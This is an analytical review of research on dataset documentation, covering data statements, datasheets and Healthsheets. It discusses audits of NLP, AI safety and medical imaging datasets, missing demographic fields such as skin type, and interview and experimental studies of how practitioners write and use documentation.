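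In 2022, the conferences introduced a checklist to get authors to think about data, annotation and ethics. *Who Annotates in NLP* found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain in reporting, which had improved steadily from 2018 to 2021, rose slightly in 2022 and improved more slowly afterwards. The researchers suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, but they can't tell what would have happened without it.

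### A nearly empty entry in NatCS

A count of data statements would also have to deal with fields that are filled in name only. Gung, Moeng and colleagues (2023), in *NATCS*, introduced a collection of nearly 7,000 simulated customer service conversations created at Amazon. Their paper has a data statement that cites Bender and Friedman and uses several of the 2018 headings. Under "Speaker Demographics" they write:

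> We do not have detailed speaker demographics

They add only that there are male and female speakers "from a variety of age ranges". The entry for annotators is nearly identical, with one more sentence about their training.

An auditor who checks whether the field has any text would score this as 1, while one who wants the number of people in each age group would score it as 0. Both scores are valid, but they would give very different impressions of how well researchers document the people in their data.

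The entry is still useful because, like an explicit "unknown", it shows developers that they need to run their own tests. The other entries are more informative. The speakers and writers were hired workers fluent in US English, and the curators didn't aim for any particular variety of it. A company whose callers mostly speak Indian English could tell that it needs other data for testing. Every annotator had formal training in linguistics, from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate, so their labels may differ from those of ordinary crowdworkers.

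However, Gung and colleagues don't explain why the details are missing. The workers came through a paid vendor, so somebody could have invited them to fill in a short form. (Studies of practitioners look at why people leave such fields empty.)

The same data statement also shows how a fuller entry can mislead. Its "Speech Situation" entry says that the speakers talked to each other on the phone, but the paper's account of the method says that pairs of participants acted out the conversations in the same room. One of these descriptions is almost certainly wrong. The difference could matter, since people who can see each other may leave more unsaid. An audit of completeness would miss the discrepancy because the field is filled in.

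### When one statement covers several languages

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, an audit from August 2026, checks documentation against the data as well as for completeness. The datasets help developers test whether AI systems produce or detect harmful content, such as hate speech. The audit covers Hausa, which has little data, Swahili, which has more, and French, which has plenty. The auditors examined each language in a dataset separately, for a total of 25 language parts from 20 datasets.

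For each part, they filled in 31 fields, such as who wrote the text, who labelled it, how far the annotators agreed and whether anyone could download it. They compared the paper's description with its tables for individual languages, and then with the available files. Several collections looked weaker after these checks.

| Collection | Overall description | What the auditors found for one language |
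|---|---|---|
| XTREMESPEECH | A full data statement for four countries | Agreement of 0.13 in the Kenyan part |
| UbuntuGuard | Comparable coverage of ten African languages | Hausa policy documents scored 66.37 for translation quality, below the creators' own threshold of 70 |
| TukaBench | 986 Hausa prompts | Only 300 available to download |

UbuntuGuard allows an unusually fair comparison of Hausa and Swahili because its creators put both through the same process. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the problem lay with one kind of Hausa text and not with Hausa translation in general. A single quality score for the collection, or even for Hausa, could have hidden the problem.

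Only six of the 25 language parts had a figure for annotator agreement in that language. The six included the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, which had the lowest agreement in the audit. XTREMESPEECH's creators otherwise took great care, recruiting local fact-checkers to label the data and reporting and discussing the low agreement in their paper. But their data statement described the collection only as a whole.

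The 0.13 is a kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

XTREMESPEECH sorts extreme speech into three levels: derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that two annotators each label 70% of passages derogatory, 20% exclusionary and 10% dangerous. If they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of passages. If they actually agree on 60%, kappa is (0.60 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or 0.13, and most of their agreement could be luck.

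Kappa depends heavily on how researchers calculate chance agreement. Some versions assume that all labels are equally likely. In this example, chance agreement would then be one in three, and the same 60% agreement would give a kappa of 0.40. The audit's two best scores, 0.75 and 0.66 for Hausa datasets, come from this kind of formula, so they aren't directly comparable with scores from the other kind. A data statement should name the formula and, ideally, give the raw agreement.

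The auditors think the low Kenyan score reflects the categories more than the annotators, because a scale designed for comparing countries may draw distinctions that local people don't recognise. That is plausible, though unclear passages or brief training could have the same effect. A developer can't expect a system trained on such inconsistent labels to learn a clear rule. The labels also make testing less reliable, because a system can lose marks for disagreeing with a label that another annotator would also have rejected.

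An average can hide low annotator agreement in one country or language. If the other three countries in XTREMESPEECH had each scored 0.60, an invented figure, the average for the collection would be 0.48. That looks mediocre but usable, even though one country's labels are close to chance. The auditors recommend a table with a row for each language, showing the amount of data, how the creators produced it and how well the annotators agreed. A data statement could include such a table without changing its fields.

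Recording more detail can put annotators at risk. Reporting their demographics by language makes the groups smaller and individuals easier to identify, so a data statement may have to report agreement for each language but demographics only for the whole team. Measuring agreement also requires several people to read the same abusive posts. The creators of one Hausa dataset chose not to measure it, to protect their annotators. The auditors accept this reason but want creators to state it, so that readers know the labels are unverified.

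Only one person assessed each language part in the audit, and the team didn't measure how often two auditors would agree. They found datasets through citations and searches, so they probably missed some. The examples in the table are more reliable than the auditors' severity ratings because anyone can check them against published figures and files.

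## Audits of what medical datasets record

STANDING Together's recommendations specify what medical curators should record but don't include a form to fill in. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) investigated how well existing forms would meet this need. They had faced the question when choosing a format for AI-READI, a diabetes dataset from a US National Institutes of Health programme. They compared the content of five formats, searched for completed examples, and surveyed people who produce or use health data. Data statements were not among the five, so the results apply to them only indirectly.

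### What the five formats cover

The five formats were the datasheet, the dataset nutrition label, the data card, the Healthsheet and accountability documentation. The last is Heinke and colleagues' name for a set of three documents that Google researchers modelled on the records software engineers keep.

The formats often cover the same fact in different words, so the team broke every question down into items, each briefly describing one piece of information, such as who funded the dataset. Six people did this, one for each format and one for the STANDING Together recommendations, and then settled disagreements together. This produced 138 distinct items, of which 76 (55%) appear in only one format.

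| Format | Items | Items in no other format | Completed documents found | Health datasets among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 47 | 1 | 176 | 11 |
| Dataset nutrition label | 43 | 14 | 24 | 4 |
| Accountability documentation | 49 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthsheet | 67 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Data card | 53 | 28 | 55 | 1 |

The Healthsheet has the most items, including nearly everything in the datasheet. Many of the items found only in the data card are technical, such as statistics for each data field and how extreme values are treated. Only the nutrition label covers who wrote the documentation and how well they knew the dataset.

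The STANDING Together recommendations break down into 51 items. The Healthsheet covers 29 of them (57%), more than any other format, and the data card covers the fewest, 16 (31%). Thirteen of the items the experts agreed on, about a quarter, are in none of the five formats. These include the creators' competing interests, their attempts to reduce bias, and any bias the labelling may have introduced. Version 3 of the data statement would fill at least one of these gaps, because it has a place for conflicts of interest.

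These counts depend on how the team divided up the questions, and only one person made the first attempt at each format. A curator can also add information that a template doesn't mention, especially in a data card, which people can adapt freely. A curator filling in a Healthsheet could therefore still include the 22 items missing from it, but might overlook them.

### How many completed documents exist

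To find completed examples, Heinke and colleagues searched the papers that introduced each format, the articles that cited those papers, and the code-sharing site GitHub. They gathered 3,077 candidates, discarded most with a keyword filter, and screened 919 by hand. They report 260 documents describing 254 datasets, although their counts for the individual formats add up to 257. Only 18 of the documents, about 7%, described health data.

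Citations of the datasheet paper were a poor measure of how often datasheets were used. The team was able to analyse 1,332 of the 1,888 works that cited the paper, and only 64 of the works it analysed contained or mentioned a datasheet for an actual dataset.

The true number of documents is almost certainly higher. The citation search dates from March 2024 and the GitHub search from September 2024. The citation search kept only English-language journal articles that one university's library could supply, although a lot of AI research appears at conferences. It also couldn't find documents that hospitals and companies keep private. The team may have missed published examples too. It counted two Healthsheets, but Rostamzadeh and colleagues had tried the format on three datasets in 2022. Still, these formats could be common in medicine only if the search missed a great many documents.

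### The survey, and the cost of one Healthsheet

Heinke and colleagues surveyed 29 people between July and September 2024. Five produced health data, 14 used it to develop AI, and ten did both. Each reviewed the template for one randomly chosen format and could then review others.

Data users rated the formats useful or very useful in 37 of 45 ratings. Data producers rated how difficult the documents were to prepare, and of their 24 ratings, ten were neutral and six were "difficult". The datasheet did best, with three of its five ratings "easy" or "very easy".

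The participants rated blank templates, so they judged how useful the information would be if somebody supplied it. Their answers don't show that they would read a finished document or change their plans because of it. The team recruited participants through research meetings, social media and its own contacts, and 62% had already prepared or used one of the formats, which suggests the group was unusually interested. Heinke and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory.

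Some of the answers are also hard to interpret. The paper states that 25 participants (86%) had heard of at least one format but that 27 had heard of the datasheet, which can't both be right. Participants also listed consent procedures among the things missing from the datasheet, although it has questions about consent. They may have wanted more detail or read the template quickly.

The team's own Healthsheet for AI-READI involved more than 15 people and took over two months. Bender and Friedman had estimated two to three hours for a data statement once the information is available. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AI-READI combines several types of data, the Healthsheet has 83 questions, and the two months may have included few hours of actual work. But a small clinic that wants to share its records probably can't spare 15 people, and Heinke and colleagues know of no career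 or funding rewards for doing this work.

### The BEAMRAD audit

A dataset without a Healthsheet may still have a paper or website that contains the same facts. *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets* (Galanty, Luitse and colleagues, 2024) presents BEAMRAD, a questionnaire for checking what these sources record. It has 45 items in 11 sections and is based on the datasheet and two medical guidelines, one for image-analysis competitions and one for reviewing studies of prediction models.

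The audit covered 37 public datasets released between January 2019 and June 2023. Of these, 15 contained MRI scans, 5 contained photographs of the back of the eye, and 17 contained electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The percentage for each item excludes datasets to which that item didn't apply.

| Information | Share of datasets that reported it |
|---|---|
| Why the creators made the dataset | 95% |
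| Where they collected the data | 92% |
| Recording device | 86% |
| Ethics approval | 76% |
| Patient attributes, such as age and sex | 59% |
| When they collected the data | 46% |
| Instructions for annotators | 26% |
| Limitations | 19% |
| Missing data | 14% |

Rondina and colleagues found a similar pattern in general-purpose datasets, whose documentation usually covered what the data were for but seldom warned about unsuitable uses.

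Inclusion criteria, which determine who could be in a dataset, are a basic part of a curation rationale. Galanty and colleagues give conflicting figures for how many of the 37 datasets reported them. They give a total of 26 (70%), but their shares of 60% for MRI, 80% for eye photographs and 30% for ECGs would make only about 18, or roughly half.

Descriptions of the annotators ranged from the single word "expert" to a full account of their training. In one collection of eye photographs, the creators trained and tested the annotators, then kept checking their work. The creators removed any annotator whose performance fell below a set level and had others relabel all of the images. A developer can judge the reliability of the labels much better from this account than from the word "expert".

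The audit also allows a rough test of whether guidelines improve documentation. The scans and eye photographs came from Grand Challenge, a website for image-analysis competitions, which have had a reporting guideline since 2018. The ECGs came from PhysioNet, a repository where the team found no specific guideline for describing datasets. Galanty and colleagues found no significant difference in how much information the two groups of datasets provided. This is weak evidence that a guideline alone changes little, since the sample was small and scans need different documentation from ECGs. They also cite a study of competitions registered with a medical imaging society from 2021 to 2023, in which 76% didn't adequately report their labelling instructions, although the guideline required a link to them.

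### Skin images

Skin datasets are the clearest example of how an important attribute can go unrecorded. Dermatologists often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its reaction to sunlight, from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. Ethnicity is only a rough substitute for skin type.

*Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) examined 21 open datasets containing 106,950 images. The patient's age was available for 76.4% of the images and sex for 77.5%, but skin type for only 2.1% and ethnicity for 1.3%. Of the 2,436 images with any information about skin type, ten showed type V and one type VI.

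*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent review that combined 29 public datasets with a total of 1,135,082 images, about ten times as many as Wen and colleagues covered. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues trained a program to estimate missing details from the images. This raised the share of images with a skin type by 97.1 percentage points, so at most 2.9% can have had one originally. The two reviews differ in scope, because Wen and colleagues included only datasets with skin cancers, but there is little sign that recording skin type became more common as the number of images grew.

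Using the program's estimates, Gröger and colleagues calculate that types V and VI make up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. The program is much less reliable for individual images. On photographs from Brazil that it hadn't seen in training, it scored 0.29 out of 1 at identifying the six skin types, while random guessing scored 0.20. Most of its mistakes were between neighbouring types, so they distort the overall proportions less than the score might suggest. Gröger and colleagues note that the estimated proportions resemble those in the labelled images, but this isn't independent confirmation because the program learned from those images.

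Other reviews count datasets instead of images. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024), in *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, found that only three of 54 datasets recorded skin type. According to their table, 19 recorded age, 18 gender and 17 ethnicity. Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026), in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, identified 35 public datasets in earlier reviews, and only three had skin tone labels.

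Alipour and colleagues found ethnicity in 17 of 54 datasets, and Wen and colleagues found it for 1.3% of images, but the two audits may have counted different things. For example, Alipour and colleagues count a 2020 collection of 33,126 images as reporting ethnicity. Wen and colleagues examined the same collection, yet found ethnicity for only 1,415 images across all 21 of their datasets. Alipour and colleagues may have accepted a general description of the patients, while Wen and colleagues looked for a value attached to each image. Developers need image-level values to calculate error rates for each group.

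Gröger and colleagues also found that some datasets with different names are nearly the same. SkinCAP, for example, appears to be a subset of Fitzpatrick17k. A developer who trained a program on Fitzpatrick17k and tested it on SkinCAP would be testing it on its training images, and the score would be too high. Curators could prevent this mistake by filling in the data statement's field for source datasets.

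### Eye images

Eye datasets have similar gaps. In *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (2021), Khan, Liu and colleagues identified 94 open datasets and judged that age, sex and ethnicity were poorly reported, even as totals for a whole dataset.

Two more recent reviews cover studies that test AI for eye care. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, published in May 2025, covers 192 datasets or groups of patients used to test commercial AI products. The studies reported age for 52% of these datasets or groups, sex for 51% and ethnicity for 21%. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (2026) found no steady improvement across 268 studies. The share that reported race, ethnicity or ancestry was 46% in 2020, 24% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 35% in 2023. Both reviews measure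 what researchers put in their papers, so some of the missing details may exist in the datasets themselves.

Some eye researchers have begun to publish datasheets, including at least two since Heinke and colleagues finished their search. *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset for diagnosing diseases of the macula, the central part of the retina. *A Datasheet for the INSIGHT Moorfields Cornea Anterior Segment Dataset (CADMUS)* (2026) covers 945,243 images from 22,482 patients at Moorfields, an eye hospital in London, and includes a table of age, sex and ethnicity.

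The Moorfields datasheet would do well in an audit of completeness, but some of its figures are unclear. It gives the share of patients with more than one visit as 96.1%, but the count beside it, 5,676, is only about 25% of all patients. The ethnicity table puts 24.9% of patients under "Other Ethnic Groups", so a developer can't tell which ethnic groups a quarter of the patients belong to. That quarter may include patients of unknown ethnicity, because the table has no row for them.

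### What a hospital can't check

Suppose a hospital is considering a program that detects skin cancer, and many of its patients have dark skin. The developer tested the program on 1,000 images of cancers, 950 on lighter skin and 50 on darker skin. The program found 874 of the 950 (92%) but only 25 of the 50 (50%). Overall, it found 899 of the 1,000, or about 90%.

If nobody recorded skin type, the hospital sees only the 90%. It can't tell whether the test included anyone with dark skin, let alone how well the program worked for them.

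If the documentation gives totals for each skin type, the hospital learns that only 50 of the cancers were on darker skin. It can also work out that the 90% is little reassurance, because the 101 cancers the program missed could have included all 50.

If every image is labeled with a skin type, the developer or an independent researcher can compare the program's detection rates across skin types. They would find that the program detected half of the cancers on darker skin, although with only 50 images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Even this imprecise estimate would be enough to make the hospital run its own test before using the program on patients.

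Checking whether a program does worse for a combined group, such as older women with dark skin, requires data on each attribute for the same person. Of the three skin datasets in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), only one had age and sex, and only the other two had skin type, so none could be used for this check. The two with skin type also had no patient identifiers, so the researchers couldn't make sure that pictures of the same person didn't appear in both the training and test data.

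Partial records also cause problems. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) started with 81,155 images and discarded 10,312 because they lacked the patient's age. It also removed 804 of the 2,298 records in a smaller Brazilian dataset because they lacked the patient's sex. If the discarded patients differed from the rest, for example by having less serious cases, the results would describe only the kind of patient whose records were complete.

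A recorded value can also be wrong. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* included one chest X-ray from a patient whose age was recorded as 238. The researchers treated that age as missing, but they could not have noticed if somebody had typed 38 instead of 83.

The reason for a gap affects what the hospital can do about it. *Structuring Variability in Human Gait Datasets* (2026), a review of datasets about how people walk, recommends distinguishing between details that curators never collected, details they collected but didn't release, and details they left out for ethical reasons. If the curators have patients' skin types but can't release them, they may be able to run the test themselves and send the hospital the error rates, but if they never collected skin types, the hospital needs other data.

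### Reports on authorised medical devices

Hospitals often buy finished products and never see the datasets behind them. In the United States, they can read the public summary for a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. These summaries set out the evidence for a product but are not dataset documentation. A manufacturer can have a well-documented dataset and still publish very little about it.

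*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined the summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024. Of these summaries, 73 (43.5%) reported patients' sex and 26 (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites an earlier study of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023, in which 3.6% of summaries reported race or ethnicity and 0.9% of devices had information on socioeconomic status.

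Reporting may therefore have improved, but the figures come from different teams, and results vary with what each team counts as demographic information. The study of 692 devices found no demographic information in 77.9% of summaries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found no demographic information about the study population for 95.5% of devices and no assessment of bias for 91.3%. It also cautions that a public summary may omit material the manufacturer gave the FDA.

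A manufacturer may therefore have tested a device on different groups even if the summary doesn't mention it. Published studies don't reliably provide the missing information. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026), a review of radiology products by a single researcher, identifies the failure to disclose age, sex and race in validation studies as a key obstacle to checking for bias. To find out how well a product works for its own patients, a hospital may have to get the results for each group from the manufacturer, or record the relevant attributes and test the product itself.

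## Studies of people who write and read dataset documentation

Audits can show which facts are missing from documentation, but researchers have to observe or question people to learn why writers leave those facts out and how readers use the facts they find. Much of this research concerns datasheets or fairness work in general, so it applies to data statements only indirectly.

### An experiment with face-recognition data

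Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, watched 23 machine learning engineers work with an unfamiliar dataset and gave about half of them a datasheet for it. She recruited them through a meetup group, online forums and other participants. Their experience ranged from a few weeks to 15 years, and eight were students.

In the task, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat thieves and spot suspicious behaviour. Everyone received this description and 171 photographs. The photographs were presented as a random sample from a larger collection, but Boyd had chosen them so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared white. Software trained on such a collection is likely to make more mistakes with the faces of women and of people who don't appear white. The project also raised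 questions about privacy and about treating shoppers as suspects before they had done anything wrong.

Boyd randomly assigned 11 people to receive the datasheet and 12 to work without it. She wrote the datasheet herself, combining real information about the photographs with invented details. It stated that the photographs came from a website with mostly male and white users, and that the people in them hadn't necessarily agreed to this use. It left out the problems with the shops' plans.

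The participants spent about 25 minutes deciding whether and how to use the photographs while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans. She asked directly about ethical or legal issues only at the end, so she could tell who had raised an issue without being asked. She analysed three activities separately: noticing an ethical issue, working out its details, and deciding what to do about it.

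### Noticing a problem

Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet read at least part of it. Three complained about its length and turned to something else, but came back to it when they had questions about the data.

| When the person first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without a datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
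| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The difference in unprompted noticing is large (64% against 33%), but the groups were small. If the datasheet had no effect and the same 11 people would have spoken up anyway, random assignment would still have put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time.

Of the seven people who had a datasheet and raised an issue, four first did so while reading it, which makes a real effect more plausible. The other three were looking at the photographs or the project description, as were the four people who raised an issue without a datasheet. But some of the four datasheet readers might have noticed a problem later without it.

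The difference was smaller for biased training data, the issue closest to fairness. Five people with a datasheet and four without one raised it while they worked. Two of the four people whose first issue came from the datasheet were worried about consent instead.

In her abstract, Boyd writes that people with datasheets noticed issues earlier and more often. However, she did not report how long participants took to first recognize an issue, because she couldn't always tell when they had. Some made an ambiguous remark, such as calling face recognition "scary", before they clearly described a problem.

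The datasheet prompted people to notice six issues, three of which came from technical passages. One reader saw that the curators had selected the photographs at random, then wondered who used the source website and how the curators had decided what counted as a face. Boyd takes this as support for Bender and Friedman's view that plain facts about a dataset can help people reason about its effects. Three instances are not much evidence, but they are encouraging for data statements, which consist mostly of such facts.

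Simply asking about ethical issues also worked well. Everyone without a datasheet named at least one issue by the end of the interview. Boyd therefore suggests that organisations could ask engineers about ethical issues from time to time, but not so routinely that they answer "no" out of habit.

But raising a question doesn't provide the facts needed to answer it. One participant without a datasheet mentioned a well-known project on bias in face recognition within 90 seconds of starting. The same person then looked at the photographs and thought them "almost uniformly distributed", although nearly nine in ten showed people who appeared white. The datasheet would have contradicted that impression.

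### Understanding the problem

Participants who explored an issue aloud spent from 33 seconds to more than nine minutes on it. The datasheet group did most of this exploration with the datasheet on screen.

One reader used the documentation to look for further problems. After learning that every photograph contained a face, this person asked whether a program had checked the photographs. If so, the collection might include only faces that software could already recognise easily.

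Another reader joked about not caring as they read much of the document. Then they saw that the answer was no to a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," they said, and began to think about more than the technical task.

Boyd couldn't tell whether the datasheet improved people's understanding overall. Only three of the people without the datasheet explored an issue aloud, and two of them did so for more than seven minutes.

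Readers of the same datasheet also disagreed about what would be acceptable. One worried that a false match could bring police who would mistake a shopper's wallet for a gun. Another would rather have extra false alarms than miss a thief. More information about the photographs wouldn't settle how much harm to innocent shoppers is worth risking to prevent theft.

### Deciding what to do

Few participants made decisions about ethical issues without prompting, so Boyd couldn't properly compare those who had a datasheet with those who didn't. Four participants considered replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. She suggests that the datasheet's extra detail may have given them the confidence to reject the data. But the one person who considered stopping the project didn't have a datasheet. Many participants worried about privacy, but only two considered doing anything to protect it.

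Most of the remedies participants proposed addressed the lack of diversity in the photographs, partly because Boyd asked what other data they would want. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers or the US population, some wanted equal numbers from each group, and others wanted the system to be similarly accurate for each group. One wanted the photographs to match the criminal population, which could build past bias in policing into the system.

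Participants who noticed a problem didn't always find a good solution. One planned to darken the skin in photographs of light-skinned people. Another considered this but decided against it because people's facial features differ too.

Nobody trained a model, so the experiment can't show whether a datasheet leads to a fairer system. The conditions also made participants more likely to notice problems than they would be at work. They knew they were being watched, had few other documents to read, and were using data with glaring faults. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were in the news. Boyd also classified the remarks herself, using recordings that showed who had a datasheet.

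### Filling in a datasheet without thinking about harm

Gebru and colleagues expected datasheets to help their writers as well as their readers, by making dataset creators reflect. Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied the writers in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022). In summer 2020, they interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company, asked them to answer 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and then interviewed them again.

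The participants thought that datasheets could preserve knowledge when colleagues left, help new team members and make it easier to find suitable data. But they didn't connect the questions with responsible AI, the effort to make AI systems fair, safe and respectful of privacy, until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. Even a participant who had trained to be their team's contact for responsible AI mentioned it only after listing other benefits and being prompted.

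Their answers help explain the gaps that auditors find. Five participants answered "no" to a question about whether there were tasks the dataset shouldn't be used for. Others mentioned only restrictions set by law or company policy. One objected to "speculating" about how the data might affect people, and another said that nobody could predict the future. Participants mostly wanted to know whether they were allowed to use a dataset, and thought less about whether they should. Rondina and colleagues found the same imbalance in public repositories.

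Many participants also wrote mainly for themselves. They left technical terms unexplained and skipped requests for more detail. When the form asked for a description of the labels, one participant wrote only that the comments had labels.

One participant gave a blunt reason for keeping it short:

> My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork.

Several participants thought that the best documentation was the code that collected and processed the data. Code can show exactly which records a filter removed, and it's less likely to go out of date than a separate document. But a curation rationale should also cover why the curators chose that filter and whose data it affected, which code usually doesn't show.

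Some participants weren't sure what to document. Ten of the 14 chose datasets that kept growing, although the researchers had asked for fixed ones, and a description of a growing dataset can soon become outdated. Several described datasets that combined others, where writers may not know whether to describe the combination or each of its sources.

Practitioners didn't always read existing documentation either. One said that most colleagues glanced at the team's wiki page and then arranged a meeting to ask questions. In Boyd's experiment, by contrast, participants had no colleague who knew the data, and nearly all of them read the datasheet.

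Running into problems with undocumented data seemed to strongly motivate people to write documentation. One team had used a dataset with no record of its origin, and a member called it useful data that was "useless just because there was no documentation". The team then began keeping its own short records of where data came from. Those records met the team's immediate need but wouldn't necessarily help an outsider judge whether the data suited a particular population.

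Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets. They gave participants the full list of questions at once, whereas Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting the questions and answering them at different stages of a project. Some of the participants' frustration may therefore come from how the exercise was set up. Many of the datasets contained business metrics or event logs, where harm to particular groups may be less obvious than in a collection of face images.

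Some participants found the questions thought-provoking, and one began thinking about other datasets while answering them. So writing a datasheet can make people reflect, but not necessarily about fairness. Heger and colleagues recommend more explicit prompts, with guidance on how particular features of a dataset could cause harm and what to do about it.

### Fairness at work

Two interview studies published in 2025 describe the working conditions in which people would write or use dataset documentation. Both are about fairness work more broadly, so they can't show how well any particular format performs.

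Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries. Their invitation didn't mention fairness, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. They found gaps in how teams documented fairness requirements, which state what a system must do to treat people fairly. Teams also often ranked fairness below model performance, deadlines and missing features.

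Some participants confused fairness with accuracy. One said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if it was more than 80% accurate. But a model can be accurate overall and still make many errors on a small group. Someone who doesn't know this might read a complete table of patient demographics and see no reason to test the groups separately.

Practitioners often see data as a source of unfairness, which is a more hopeful sign for documentation. When Boufaied and colleagues asked for examples of fairness concerns, 13 of the 26 participants described problems with data quality, balance or representation. However, the interviewers had explained fairness to participants who were unfamiliar with it, which may have influenced some answers.

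In 2022, Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 people who built recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that users see (*Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, 2025). The participants worked at seven large technology companies, and all spent 10% or less of their time on fairness.

About half of the participants had trouble reusing fairness measures that their own companies had developed earlier. They could find the code but not the explanation of when or why to use it. Yan and colleagues call this backlog of missing explanations "documentation debt". The trouble it caused is a good reason to doubt the view of some participants in Heger and colleagues' study that code alone is enough. One participant thought documentation was a good idea but didn't know how specific to be.

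These interviews also offer a little evidence about when people act on information. Most participants could decide for themselves whether to follow advice from their company's fairness team. One said engineers would normally remove a single feature if the team asked, but a change requiring a lot of work would need a broader discussion. Participants found it easier to work with legal teams, who got involved early and gave clear instructions with reasons.

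A data statement doesn't have the authority of a legal team. It might show that a speech dataset has no older speakers, but someone still has to decide whether that matters, find better data and get time to make the change. A developer with a deadline next week may understand the problem and release the system anyway.

### Many tools, little evidence

In *From Reflection to Repair*, Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 publications about dataset documentation, found through searches in February 2025. They classify 51 as proposals for tools and only eight as studies of documentation in practice. They count lists of questions and guidelines as tools, as well as software. The count of proposals is loose, since it includes a paper on dataset watermarking and Rondina and colleagues' audit.

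The eight studies include Boyd's experiment, Heger and colleagues' interviews, and audits, but the audits can't show whether documentation changes anyone's decisions. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that most of the publications offered little evidence that the tools could achieve their goals.

One barrier to adoption is that the creators of documentation tools disagree about what documentation is for. Some want to make dataset creators reflect, while others want to help users check a dataset quickly or to organize scattered records. These aims can conflict. Open-ended questions may encourage reflection, but a busy user may prefer a page of statistics. Employers asked to pay for documentation also have trouble judging whether it worked if nobody has defined success.

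The work of documenting a dataset is another barrier, and people who create documentation tools often overlook part of it. A datasheet includes a question about how much crowdworkers earned, but the person filling it in may not have access to payment records. Annotators' demographics can be equally hard to get when a vendor supplies the workers, as one did for the customer service dataset NatCS.

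Some questions also require judgments that a technical team may not be qualified to make, such as whether text from an unfamiliar culture would offend people there. Estimates of the time needed vary widely, though they cover different formats. One study in the review gives six to 24 hours for one type of AI documentation template, while Heinke and colleagues' team spent over two months on a Healthsheet.

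Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues also found that many creators published a template or software but left for later the question of how it would fit into the systems and approval processes people already used. The 2024 paper on data statements by McMillan-Major and colleagues is one of the exceptions, because it gives a concrete example of a link with research ethics review. The example is a plan for getting people to use data statements and doesn't show that they do.

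Thirty of the 51 proposals didn't mention involving the people affected, such as users, in the design. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues recommend pausing the development of new tools and doing more research on what institutions need to provide. That seems sensible, since another template won't give an engineer more time or access to a vendor's records. But they inferred the barriers mainly from how creators described their tools. They didn't ask practitioners why they had or hadn't used the tools, and they couldn't examine companies' private tools.

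### Why downloads don't measure fairness

Downloads are a limited measure of success, though a convenient one because sites such as Hugging Face already count them. A rise in downloads shows only that more people obtained a dataset or model. They may have come for clear installation instructions and never looked at the section on limitations.

Good documentation can even reduce downloads. Suppose a speech dataset's page gains a warning that none of its speakers is over 60. A developer making software for care homes reads the warning and chooses another dataset. The warning has helped the developer avoid unsuitable data, but the first dataset has one fewer download.

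Researchers could test whether documentation attracts users by adding it to randomly chosen dataset pages. To learn whether it affects fairness, they would also have to find out what those users built and compare the errors those systems made for different groups.

### Letting a program write the draft

Automation could remove some of the work. In Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues' review, 25 of the tools relied on people to write the documentation, 17 combined human writing with automation, and nine were almost fully automatic. Both kinds that use automation have become more common as language models have improved. One program in the review, DataDoc Analyzer, takes about a minute to analyse a document it hasn't seen before.

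Language models can be good at finding facts that somebody has already written down, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in *Who Annotates in NLP*. Writing a whole data statement is harder, because much of the information it needs may not be in any paper or file.

The main objection to automating documentation is Gebru and colleagues' argument that creators should reflect as they write. Participants in Heger and colleagues' study wanted as much automation as possible, but the researchers warned that automating that much would work against reflection.

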